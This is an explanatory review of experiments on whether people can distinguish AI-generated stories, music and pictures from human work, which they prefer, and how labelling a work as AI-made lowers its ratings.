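The novelist Mark Lawrence has run two public tests with fantasy readers. Lawrence (2025), *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, describes the second, for which he and three other established authors, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Miles Cameron, each wrote a very short story about a demon. ChatGPT 5 wrote four more, according to the newsletter post *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. About 3,000 people voted on who wrote the first story, and 1,129 rated the eighth. Most voters were right about three stories and wrong about three, and the vote was evenly split on the other two. An AI story was rated highest, and the AI stories also had a higher average rating than the human ones. In Lawrence's first test, two years earlier, the human authors had done better on the whole.

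Large majorities correctly thought that Lawrence's own story was human and wrongly thought that Wurts's was AI. Thousands of votes show precisely how this audience judged each story, but the test compared only four human stories with four AI ones. Lawrence says that it wasn't scientifically rigorous and that these authors normally write long novels. The essay *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* objects that most of the eight stories were terrible, including two of the four human ones, and that the only competent one was by a human. If so, the test showed that ChatGPT 5 could match novelists at something they don't do well.

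A quiz compared a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with more celebrated human writing. Tures, in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, reports that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published it in the New York Times on March 9, 2026. The model received each human passage and an instruction to write its own version in its own voice. The essay *Problems with AI prose* lists how readers' preferences divided.

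| Human passage | Preferred the human's | Preferred Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| *Blood Meridian* (Cormac McCarthy) | 50% | 50% |
| *A Wizard of Earthsea* (Ursula K. Le Guin) | 51% | 49% |
| *The Demon-Haunted World* (Carl Sagan) | 35% | 65% |
| *Wolf Hall* (Hilary Mantel) | 56% | 44% |
| "The Fish" (Elizabeth Bishop) | 52% | 48% |

An even split can mean that readers hardly cared which passage they chose, or that half of them strongly preferred each one. The essay's author preferred the human passage every time and argues that Claude's images don't make sense when examined closely. For example, Claude's answer to Le Guin illustrates the idea that every cure has a price with a fever that "will rise again somewhere", which isn't a price. A commenter under the essay defended another of Claude's passages as "really good", so close reading doesn't settle which writing is better. Read, in *What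 do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, calls the quiz a "deeply defective experiment", but he also thinks that most people would struggle to identify well-prompted AI writing and would probably prefer it.

More controlled tests give similar results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 516 college-educated general readers compare excerpts without knowing who wrote them. They favoured the AI's writing (odds ratio 1.82), although trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. The general readers barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.08), so their overall preference was modest and individual tastes varied widely. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who also didn't know the source rated human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity. The ratings differed reliably on only two, authenticity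 and elaboration, and the AI stories scored higher on both.

In most of these tests, readers knew that AI might be involved and may have been looking for it. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, avoided this by not mentioning AI to 20 volunteers at a public library in northern Italy. They read one story by Alberto Moravia and two that GPT-4o had written to resemble it in plot and style. Among the 18 who rated all three, Moravia's story averaged 6.8 out of 10 and the GPT-4o stories averaged 7.3 and 7.4. That is close to a tie, given how few readers there were and that ratings varied by about two points from person to person. The GPT-4o stories reminded some readers of the Italian novelists Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, while Moravia's reminded one reader of the English novelist Nick Hornby.

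### Human and machine together

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?* from City St George's, University of London, tested whether human editing improves AI-written stories. They took the openings of 25 Japanese stories and gave each one four endings: the author's original, one GPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one GPT-4 wrote from detailed instructions, and one by a human author who worked with GPT-4 and rewrote much of its output. The judges were 58 people with backgrounds in literature or creative writing, unlike the general readers in the other tests. They ranked each story's four endings without knowing where they came from.

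The researchers gave 10 points for first place, then 7, 4 and 1, so a type of ending with average appeal would total 137.5 over the 25 stories. The collaborative endings averaged 145.0, the human originals 139.6, the endings from detailed instructions 134.6 and those from the opening alone 130.7. Only the difference between the highest and lowest averages was statistically reliable. The collaborative endings led the originals by less than a tenth of a place per story, so the study doesn't show that working with AI improved on human writing.

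The paper also reports that collaboration came last for originality, but it bases this on two focus groups with seven people in total, not on scores from the judges, who never rated originality. Some focus group members described the collaborative endings as polished and safe. The rankings are better evidence of a related pattern, in which the human endings drew both the highest and the lowest totals and the collaborative endings had totals close together. Editing may have removed what some readers loved along with what others hated. But part of the dislike may have arisen because some of the originals came from novels and seemed to skip over events when read as short excerpts.

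### Readers who can tell

Some people detect machine writing much better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions of AI in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written descriptions of a person with 50% to 52% accuracy. But it also cites evidence that people who use language models every day for writing identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the features that gave it away. The one reader in Farrell's library who spotted both machine stories taught at a university and regularly checked students' work for AI.

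Brief training seems to help much less than this kind of daily exposure. In GPT-3 research that the same paper cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. This is some evidence against Davis's prediction that five examples would be enough, although a rhyme scheme is easier to spot than most patterns in prose.

Human and AI stories differ in ways that software can detect. *StoryScope* (2026) trained software to identify the source of a story from features of its narrative. When the software made mistakes, it mostly confused one AI model with another, especially Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. About 25% of the human stories were among the tenth of the collection with the rarest combinations of features, compared with 7% of the AI stories. A reader who sees one story at a time can't notice that a model keeps writing similar ones, and nearly all tests of human readers show them only a few works.

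### What the materials leave out

Almost all the texts in these tests are short. The Times passages are a few sentences long, Lawrence's stories are a few hundred words, and the longest text, Moravia's story, is about 1,800 words. Lawrence thinks authors would clearly beat AI at 20,000 words, but he couldn't get enough people to read eight novellas. A short text leaves little room for a plot to become incoherent or for a human author to develop anything.

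In most of the tests, the model also had to imitate human writing. ChatGPT 3.5 was given a poet's name, GPT-4.5 the first part of a poem, GPT-4o a plot, and Claude the passage its own would be compared with. In each case a person had supplied some of what makes a work good, such as the subject, the form or the situation. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can come up with something worth writing about, and a model may not produce its best work when it has to imitate.

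Adding more readers can't make up for using so few works. In Asano and Bastos's study of 25 stories, the results for each kind of ending varied about ten times as much from story to story as the averages varied between the four kinds. A test with eight stories or ten poems could easily have come out differently with other works.

The models in these studies are also out of date. Anthropic has since replaced even the newest, Claude Opus 4.5. General readers went from preferring the poets to preferring the machine between GPT-2 and ChatGPT 3.5, so results from any one model may not last long. Porter and Machery also expect that what "sounds human" in a poem will shift as people see more machine writing. Readers who have seen many AI poems may come to find the same plain, regular verse suspicious.

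## Can listeners and viewers tell machine-made music and pictures, and which do they prefer?

In October 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard three keyboard pieces in the style of Johann Sebastian Bach. One was by Bach, one by Steven Larson, who taught music theory at the university, and one by EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program by the composer David Cope. Johnson (1997) reports in *Music by the numbers* that the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and that Larson was disappointed when they decided the computer had written his.

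Larson's wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played all three pieces, so the audience had only the notes to judge by. EMI's album *Bach by Design* had used a self-playing piano instead, and the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* quotes Cope's complaint that the first reviews criticised the stiff playing and hardly mentioned the composing. Three pieces on one evening can't show how well EMI composed in general, but the concert did isolate composition, which recent tests rarely do. Generators such as Suno and Udio turn a written request into a finished recording, often with a singer, so listeners can also judge by the voice and the sound quality.

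### The survey that 97% of people failed

The streaming service Deezer commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to test 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of them couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human music. Participants heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

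O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that Deezer and Ipsos counted people as failing if they misjudged any of the three tracks, so the 97% includes people who got two right.

Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5%. About 1,125 of the 9,000 people would have passed that way, but only about 270 did. So the participants can't all have been guessing at random with even odds. Something pushed their answers towards the wrong combination, and at least three things could have done so:

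- People may have said "human" too readily. Someone who hears no difference but calls 80% of tracks human will get the human track right 80% of the time and each AI track right 20% of the time. The chance of getting all three right is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%.
- One track may have fooled nearly everyone. If 80% of people were right about one track, 75% about another and 5% about the last, 3% would be right about all three, assuming that the answers were independent. These people would still have been right about 53% of the tracks overall.
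- The survey may have let people answer "don't know", which would lower the pass rate even if nobody was misled.

Deezer's announcement doesn't give the answer options or the results for each track, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right. With a 3% pass rate, people could have got anywhere from 3% to about 68% of the individual answers right. Press accounts also differ on what the task was. O'Brien says participants guessed which tracks, "if any", were AI, which gives eight possible answers. The Independent says 97% failed to pick out the human track, which a third of people would do correctly by guessing. O'Brien's version is closer to Deezer's description.

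O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. Only one person got all three right. Overall, about 13 of the 30 answers (43%) were correct, but 30 answers are too few to distinguish that result from guessing. Several people said that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and called it real, which suggests that people who know they are being tested may reason about the tester as well as the music.

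Very few people in the survey could correctly sort these three rock tracks. All 9,000 people heard the same three, so even this large sample doesn't show how often people mistake AI music for human music. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes itself as the only streaming service that tags AI music.

### Real songs in pairs

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller but much more informative test at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. The researchers took the AI songs from a Reddit community where Suno users share their own creations. The human songs came from a collection that predates Suno, drawn from Jamendo, a site for independent artists.

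Each participant heard four pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. Two pairs combined songs at random, and the other two came from a set of ten pairs that sounded alike. To build that set, the researchers used software to measure how similar the recordings were, kept only closely matched songs of the same genre, and picked ten of the most similar pairs by hand. Every participant heard both kinds of pair in random order, a design called a randomised crossover.

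A fifth pair, the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose first line said that it wasn't human, was an attention check. The analysis included only the 308 people who knew the Beethoven, answered this pair correctly and had not heard any of the other songs before.

Participants could answer that the first song was AI-made, that the second was, that both were, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Only answers that picked a single song could be right. These made up 57% of all answers, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

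| Pairs | Correct when the listener picked one song as AI |
|---|---|
| Random | 53% |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, counting only songs with lyrics | 75% |
| All | 60% |

Listeners did no better than chance at telling AI music from human music when songs were paired at random, but did clearly better when the paired songs were similar. This is probably because songs in different styles differ in many ways unrelated to AI. When the style is the same, the oddities of a synthetic voice may stand out more.

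Figueiredo and colleagues say that similarity causes the improvement, but the design doesn't fully support this. They randomised which pairs each person heard, but the similar pairs also contained different songs from the random pairs. All the random pairs drew on the same five AI songs, which may have been unusually convincing. In the researchers' main statistical model, which allows some pairs to be harder than others, the evidence for an effect of similarity is weak (p = 0.0999). A stronger test would play the same AI song next to a similar human song for some listeners and a dissimilar one for others.

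The 60% also excludes answers of "both" (20% of the time), "neither" (16%) and "can't tell" (7%). If those count as wrong, listeners got only 34% right. The 60% measures how often people choose correctly when they believe exactly one song is AI, while the 34% measures how often they correctly sort out a pair without being told that exactly one is AI.

Participants could also explain their answers, and 140 of them left 317 comments. They wrote most often about voices and lyrics, and "artificial", "generic" and "robotic" were among the most common descriptions. One listener noticed the air hitting the microphone on the singer's p's and b's. Another found the voices robotic and couldn't hear the singer moving between head voice and chest voice. A third thought one track sounded more human because it used stereo better.

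Comments about voices, sound and production were more common with right answers than with wrong ones. That doesn't prove these cues helped, because people with better ears may also be better at describing what they hear. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years were right more often, as were people who already knew about AI music services.

### A habit of answering "human"

When people judge one work at a time, their scores depend both on what they notice and on how readily they say "human". Suppose a listener hears no difference between AI and human songs but says "human" 70% of the time. She will be right about 70% of the human songs and 30% of the AI songs, and either figure alone would give a false impression of her ability to tell them apart. On Deezer's mix of two AI tracks and one human track, she would average 43%, the same as O'Brien's ten listeners.

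Psychologists separate ability from habit with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of human works that people call human, and *F* the share of AI works that they call human. Their ability to tell the works apart is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Their habit is

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2,

which is negative for people who lean towards "human" and positive for people who lean towards "AI". For the invented listener, *H* and *F* are both 70%, so *d*′ is 0 and *c* is about −0.5.

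Listeners sometimes lean towards guessing "AI" rather than "human". In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, 32 people judged eight human excerpts and eight by Jukebox, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They were right about 61% of the human excerpts and 70% of the AI ones, so they guessed "AI" slightly more often. Flaws in Jukebox's audio may have helped listeners identify its excerpts and made them more suspicious of all the music.

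Whether listeners lean towards answering "human" or "generated" can depend on the genre. *Generating Piano Music with Transformers* (2025) describes a test in which people heard piano pieces in five genres, and half the pieces were by a model. Listeners leaned towards "generated" for classical music and jazz, and towards "human" for pop, rock and soundtracks. They were right 61.2% of the time when the researchers left out "unsure" answers, and 53.6% when "unsure" counted as wrong.

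More answer options make scores harder to compare. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 melodies to 71 people with musical training. Some melodies were written by a composer, some by a program trained on the composer's songs, and some by the program and then revised by the composer. The researchers stress that listeners misjudged 54.7% of the human melodies. But someone guessing at random among the three answers would misjudge about 67%, so the listeners did somewhat better than chance, unless they just answered "human" more often than the other options. They were close to chance on the other two kinds of melody.

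### Which music people prefer

None of this shows which music people like more. In the Jukebox test, listeners rated how musical the excerpts sounded, giving the human ones an average of 3.8 and Jukebox's 2.9. Newer generators have done much better.

Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, compared music from 12 models with human tracks from Jamendo. For each of 100 sets of three tags, covering things like genre, instrument and mood, they used one clip from each model and one human track with the same tags. More than 2,500 people heard clips two at a time and chose the one they preferred. The study paired every clip, including the human track, once with every other clip for the same set of tags, which made 7,800 comparisons.

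Two versions of Suno and one of Udio beat the human tracks, and Suno v3.5 did best by a clear margin. Grötschla and colleagues also estimated a strength for each model, from which one can work out how often it would win. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of two models, the chance that listeners prefer the first is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>).

Suno v3.5, the best model, has a strength of 1.18, and Udio, a close competitor, has a strength of 0.58. At those strengths, people would choose Suno over Udio about 65% of the time. They would choose it over the weakest model, at −1.37, about 93% of the time.

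The clips lasted only ten seconds and had no vocals, although the voice gave away many Suno songs in Figueiredo's test. For longer tracks, the researchers used the ten seconds with the most energy. Listeners can judge from such a clip whether the music sounds polished, but not whether the song develops or becomes dull. The participants were all between 18 and 34. The human-made tracks were by independent artists and were chosen for their tags, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer Suno to music that is already popular.

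### Telling pictures apart

People mistook computer pictures for human ones long before modern generators existed. Figueiredo and colleagues describe a 1960s experiment in which Michael Noll used a computer to imitate a Piet Mondrian painting, and participants often couldn't tell which was which. They also cite other research in which viewers have similar trouble, including work by Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues on a 2017 system that learned existing art styles and then produced pictures that departed from them.

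In 2018, Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues had 65 people sort 60 images, half of them computer-generated, by whether a person or a computer had made them, and rate how attractive each one was. People gave lower ratings to the images they thought a computer had made. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) reports that viewers in a 2020 study by Martin Ragot and colleagues recognised 66% of human paintings and 56% of AI ones, and did better with portraits (69%) than with landscapes (53%).

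Gajewska tested 46 Polish master's students in cognitive science and computer science with pictures by OpenAI's DALL-E 2. In one task they saw an AI picture next to a human one and said which was AI, and in another they judged pictures one at a time. In some conditions the students did no better than chance. But the test used only five pairs and three single pictures, and one pair set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* against DALL-E 2's version of it, so anyone who knew the painting could tell which picture was AI.

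The largest test is the AI Art Turing Test, which the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2024 on his site Astral Codex Ten. About 11,000 readers judged 50 pictures, 24 made by humans and 26 by AI. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (Alexander, 2024) reports a median score of 60%. One person in ten would score that well by guessing, but 11,000 people guessing would average about 50%. The readers averaged 60.6%, so as a group they could tell the pictures apart a little.

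In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed all 542,208 judgments. People correctly identified 63% of the human pictures and 58% of the AI ones. The table compares this result with the earlier tests that reported both figures, using *d*′ calculated from them.

| Test | Right about human works | Right about AI works | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox music | 61% | 70% | 0.8 |
| Ragot's paintings | 66% | 56% | 0.6 |
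| AI Art Turing Test | 63% | 58% | 0.5 |

All three groups identified the human works about equally well. Their results on the AI works show that the Jukebox listeners were better at telling human from AI works, and that the viewers in the two picture tests tended to answer "human". In Alexander's test this bias was small overall, but the biases within each style were much larger.

Alexander had warned people that every style included both human and AI pictures. Even so, he calculates that if half the pictures in each style had been human, people would have called 75% of the 19th-century art human but only 31% of the digital art. They judged every Impressionist picture to be human except a Gauguin, which was the only one painted by a human. 60% of them also thought that *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which Ingres painted in 1827, was AI. It contains Greek lettering that looks like gibberish to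 people who don't read Greek.

The choice of pictures can therefore largely decide the result. People would look very bad at spotting AI if the test used AI pictures in the Impressionist style, and the same people would look good at it if the AI pictures were in a digital style. Deezer's participants heard only rock, and people who listened to the piano pieces also leaned towards "human" when the genre was rock.

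Some people are better than others at telling AI pictures from human ones. Professional artists averaged 66%, and five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right, which luck can't explain. Alexander's friend Ilzo, a digital artist, picked out AI pictures that he thought were well disguised. She objected to a picture of a ruined gateway because the ornaments didn't resemble anything and the gateway's two sides didn't match. She said a human painter who doesn't know what the details should be leaves them vague. About nine in ten test-takers also thought the picture was AI, but her explanation is still useful because it describes something a viewer can check.

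### Which pictures people prefer

People usually rated older AI pictures lower than human ones. Gajewska describes a 2019 study by Joo-Wha Hong and Nathaniel Curran in which human works scored higher for composition, expression and aesthetic value, whether the researchers attributed them to a person or to AI. Gajewska's own students rated AI pictures about as highly as human ones, but they rated only two of each.

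In the AI Art Turing Test, people named one favourite among the 50 pictures. Six of the ten most popular were AI, including the top two. Alexander concludes that most people slightly preferred AI art. The difference was small, since AI pictures made up 55.6% of favourites in Chen's analysis, compared with 52% of all the pictures in the test. The most popular picture, a riverside café, was the favourite of only about 7% of people.

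The choice of styles may account for some of that small lead. Most of the best-liked AI pictures were Impressionist, and most of the Impressionist pictures happened to be AI-made. Without the Impressionist pictures, human pictures take the top two places and AI pictures take four of the top ten.

Alexander also says that people who loathed AI art still preferred it when they didn't know which pictures were AI. Their two most common favourites were AI, but Chen and colleagues found that only 47% of this group chose an AI favourite, below the 52% expected if they had chosen at random. Among people with the most positive opinion of AI art, 60% chose one. So people's stated opinions predicted their blind choices, though much less strongly than a word like "loathe" would suggest.

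### Liking a work and thinking a person made it

People were more likely to think a picture was made by a human if it was their favourite. They said this of their favourite 76.6% of the time, while everyone else said it of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues still found a difference of 22 percentage points after allowing for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. The pattern held for all 50 pictures.

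People were more likely to call a picture human-made when it was one of their favourites, whether or not a human had made it. They called 87% of their human-made favourites human, against 65% when others judged the same pictures. For AI-made favourites the figures were 68% and 46%, also a 22-point difference. As a group, people were only slightly better at telling human pictures from AI ones among their favourites, where *d*′, a measure of that ability, was 0.16 higher.

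The same thing happens with music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80.4% of people thought the calm human song was AI and 76.5% thought the calm AI song was human. Of the 34 people who preferred the AI song, 32 believed that a human had composed it. The comparison used only one song of each kind, so the result may have more to do with those two songs than with AI music. Chang and Jing provide better evidence because they found a link between ratings and guesses even among melodies from the same program.

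The link has several possible explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, much as they tend to rate a work lower when they are told AI made it. They may also treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, as Porter and Machery suggested for poems. Something else, such as a sense that the artist meant something, may cause both the enjoyment and the guess that a person made it. People may also want their answers to be consistent.

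The order of the questions could also matter. Alexander asked for a favourite only after people had judged all the pictures, so they may have chosen from the ones they already thought were human. But Chamberlain's team randomised whether people rated or sorted the images first, and the order made no difference. The link between rating a work highly and thinking a human made it also appeared in Porter and Machery's experiment, where readers rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that each extra point for quality on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance that the reader would call the poem human.

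The link was strongest, at 25 points, among people who disliked AI art, which fits the idea that beliefs about the maker affect enjoyment. But it was still 17 points among the people who liked AI art most, so hostility to AI can't fully explain it. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy a picture without changing the picture.

Whatever the cause, the link complicates blind evaluation, because judges can still guess who made a work. Of the people who most disliked AI art, 37% picked as their favourite an AI picture that they believed a human had made. Nobody had told them who made it, but they might have chosen differently if they had guessed correctly.

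### How the works were chosen

The tests also differ in what they put in front of people, which makes their scores hard to compare.

| Test | AI works | Human works |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Two rock tracks | One track from a 1970 rock album |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit | Songs by independent artists, some matched for similarity |
| Grötschla and colleagues | One unselected clip per model for each set of tags | Independent artists' tracks with the same tags |
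| Gajewska | Mostly pictures OpenAI had posted to show what DALL-E 2 could do | Mostly pictures chosen to match the AI ones |
| Alexander | The best submissions from people who make AI art | Well-regarded works from the 15th century to the present |

Alexander's selection was the strictest. He rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided the glossy look that people associate with DALL-E. He also avoided human pictures that were easy to recognise as human, such as ones with readable text or complicated wrestling poses. His test therefore measures whether people can detect subtle differences. He says people would probably do better with the AI pictures they see in everyday life.

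Figueiredo's songs are closer to what people hear in everyday life, because the researchers didn't choose them for quality. But Suno users had presumably already discarded the songs they didn't want to share. Only Grötschla's clips were used without anyone picking the best results, and they are also the clearest case of people preferring AI music. That preference is therefore harder to attribute to selection, although it may not extend beyond ten-second instrumental clips.

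The choice of human works matters just as much. Alexander's human pictures included a Basquiat and a Gauguin, while the musicians in Grötschla's test were mostly unknown, so beating them is a lower standard. On the other hand, Alexander chose his human pictures partly for their reputation and because they weren't obviously human-made, and neither quality makes people prefer a picture when they see it on a screen. A fair test of preference would have the same person pick the most appealing works from a large pool of each kind, without knowing which were AI.

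The AI works are also getting old. The Suno songs in Figueiredo's test date from July 2023 to February 2025, and Grötschla's team collected its Suno and Udio clips in mid-2024. If synthetic voices have improved since then, the cue that Figueiredo's listeners mentioned most will be less useful now.

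## How much does a rating change when people are told that AI made the work?

Blind tests can't measure how much a rating changes when people know who made the work. *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) tested this with six short stories of about 1,000 words each. Human authors had already published three of them, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The 1,682 participants matched the US population in age, gender and race, and each read one story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The study used a crossed design, in which the researchers told some readers the truth about who had written the story and told others the opposite.

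Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, gives average absorption ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. ChatGPT's stories averaged 1.42 and the human ones 1.00. Stories labeled as human averaged 1.32 and those labeled as AI averaged 1.10, regardless of who wrote them. These four averages are in the last row and last column of the table. The other four figures are estimates, which assume that the groups were the same size and that the label changed the ratings of both kinds of story by the same amount.

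| Absorption | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written stories | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT's stories | 1.53 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Average | 1.32 | 1.10 | |

The text made about twice as much difference as the label (0.42 versus 0.22). Quality ratings show a similar pattern. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026), ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher than the human ones, and a human label added about 3%.

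A study with only truthful labels would have found that ChatGPT's stories led by 0.20, about half their real lead, and one with only false labels would have found a lead of 0.64. The first figure is the text effect minus the label effect and the second is their sum, so both hold even if the label affected one kind of story more than the other. Truthful labels would only have narrowed the gap here, but they can reverse a ranking, as in the invented example of two poems at the start.

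The label effect is smaller than the text effect but better established. Sears and Weisberg measured it by comparing the same six stories under both labels, so differences between the stories cancel out. The text effect comes from comparing three particular human stories with three ChatGPT ones, and three other human stories might have been rated higher than ChatGPT's.

People with a more positive view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-generated, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The average drop of 0.22 therefore probably includes some readers who took off a lot and others who took off little or nothing.

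### When the label matters more than the text

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) found the opposite balance with passages that were much more alike. In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin chose 30 of these, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same styles. They edited its output only to remove phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version". Each of 556 people saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

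One group saw no labels, and nothing in the task mentioned AI. A second group saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels.

| How often judges chose GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised how often people chose GPT-4's passage by 13.7 percentage points. Averaged across the two labelled groups, people chose GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time and the passage with the human label 56.9% of the time. Both figures would have been 50% if neither the text nor the label had mattered, so the label moved choices by about 6.9 points and the text by about 4.7.

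The texts in this experiment could differ less, because both writers told the same anecdote in the same style. People also saw both labels at once, which may have encouraged them to compare the makers as well as the passages. The human label named Queneau, so some people may have deferred to a famous author. Haverals and Martin tested the effect of the name by pairing "written by an award-winning AI" with "written by a human", and then "AI-authored" with "Human-authored". The shifts were about as large as before, but only AI models took these extra tests, so Queneau's name may still account for part of the shift among people.

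Similar texts may also explain the result of a survey of 260 US adults that Rachel Son and colleagues ran in May 2023. The label influenced enjoyment and perceived quality more than the story did, according to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Do People Like Scripts Written by Humans or AI Better*. But ChatGPT wrote one story, and the researchers made the "human" one by adding metaphors, similes and imagery to the same plot, according to the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts*. Readers had little reason other than the label to rate the two versions differently. The same readers could look prejudiced when they compare two similar stories and open-minded when they compare two very different ones, so the ratio of label effect to text effect isn't a good measure of prejudice.

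The direction of the label effect is much more consistent. Chu and Liu also swapped the labels on human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories, and the AI label lowered ratings whoever had written them, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues found the same preference in rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Their raters couldn't tell human from AI text in a blind test but strongly favoured text labelled "Human Generated".

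Using AI judges doesn't avoid the problem, because they also favor passages labeled as human-written. Without labels, the 13 models in the Queneau experiment chose almost evenly between the human and AI passages. Swapping the labels shifted their choices toward GPT-4's passage by 34.3 points, two and a half times the shift among people. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages by all 14, and the shift averaged 25.8 points, so the bias wasn't specific to GPT-4's writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias from human culture during training, partly through the human preferences that companies train them on. They ran the experiments in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

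### Does the AI label hurt, or does the human label help?

A gap between ratings under the two labels could mean that people mark down AI work, mark up human work, or both. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), a paper on persuasive content, states the second explanation in its title. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers also need ratings of the same kinds of work without a label.

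*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, a study of chatbots for mental health and social support, reports people's ratings of how much they empathised with personal stories. They rated the stories first without knowing the author and then, in another condition, with the true author shown. In one comparison, the AI stories came from an existing collection of ChatGPT stories. In the other, ChatGPT wrote a story based on one the participant had told.

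| Average empathy | Author not shown | Author shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories (first comparison) | 4.01 | 4.10 | +0.09 |
| ChatGPT stories from a collection | 3.83 | 3.61 | −0.22 |
| Human stories (second comparison) | 3.96 | 3.93 | −0.03 |
| ChatGPT stories based on the participant's own | 4.30 | 4.02 | −0.28 |

The human stories' scores hardly changed, while those of ChatGPT's stories fell in both comparisons. In the second, ChatGPT's stories scored clearly higher when people didn't know the author, but their lead wasn't statistically reliable when people did.

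This looks like aversion to AI rather than favouritism towards people, but someone who reads an unlabelled story about a painful experience probably already assumes that a person lived through it. A human label then confirms that assumption and can't raise the score much. If readers come to expect that unlabelled text is by AI, the same label might start to raise scores. Personal stories are also a special case because, unlike novels, they depend on the events having happened to someone, which isn't true if a machine wrote them.

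In the Queneau experiment, true labels lowered the share choosing GPT-4's passage by 7.5 percentage points from the unlabelled figure, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. These changes don't isolate the effect of the AI label either, because every labelled pair had one passage labelled as human and the other as AI.

### Sixteen experiments on the penalty

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, tried to find conditions under which the AI label stops mattering. They ran 16 preregistered experiments, for which they had recorded their plans in advance, with 27,491 people in total. In each one they kept the writing the same and changed only what readers believed about its author. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes what they tried:

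- Five experiments varied the writing itself. Readers saw poetry or prose, in the first or third person, with different emotional tones, and with characters who were humans, aliens, animals or robots.
- One experiment, with 3,590 people, asked some readers to judge the text as art and others to judge qualities such as coherence and logic.
- Five tried to change how readers saw the AI. Some readers first read articles about machines' impressive intellectual or emotional abilities. In some versions, the researchers gave the AI a name and a gender.
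- Two tested whether the AI label gave people mixed feelings. It didn't, and simply made their judgments more negative.
- Three described the work as a collaboration in which a person used AI as a tool. Some of these used award-winning stories that people had really written.

The penalty persisted throughout, and readers marked down the supposed collaborations as harshly as work they believed AI had written alone. This is a problem for writers who disclose that they use AI. In Asano and Bastos's blind test, the endings a human author wrote with GPT-4 had the highest average ranking, but readers might well have ranked them lower if they had known GPT-4 was involved.

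The penalty may be persistent but small, since with this many participants the researchers could detect even a small difference between labels. Detecting that an intervention has reduced the difference is much harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. So the experiments are strong evidence that none of these interventions removes the penalty, but weaker evidence that none of them shrinks it.

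The experiments ran for about two years, starting soon after ChatGPT's release, with participants from an online platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology. Raj says the results don't measure the quality of AI writing, since the text never varied.

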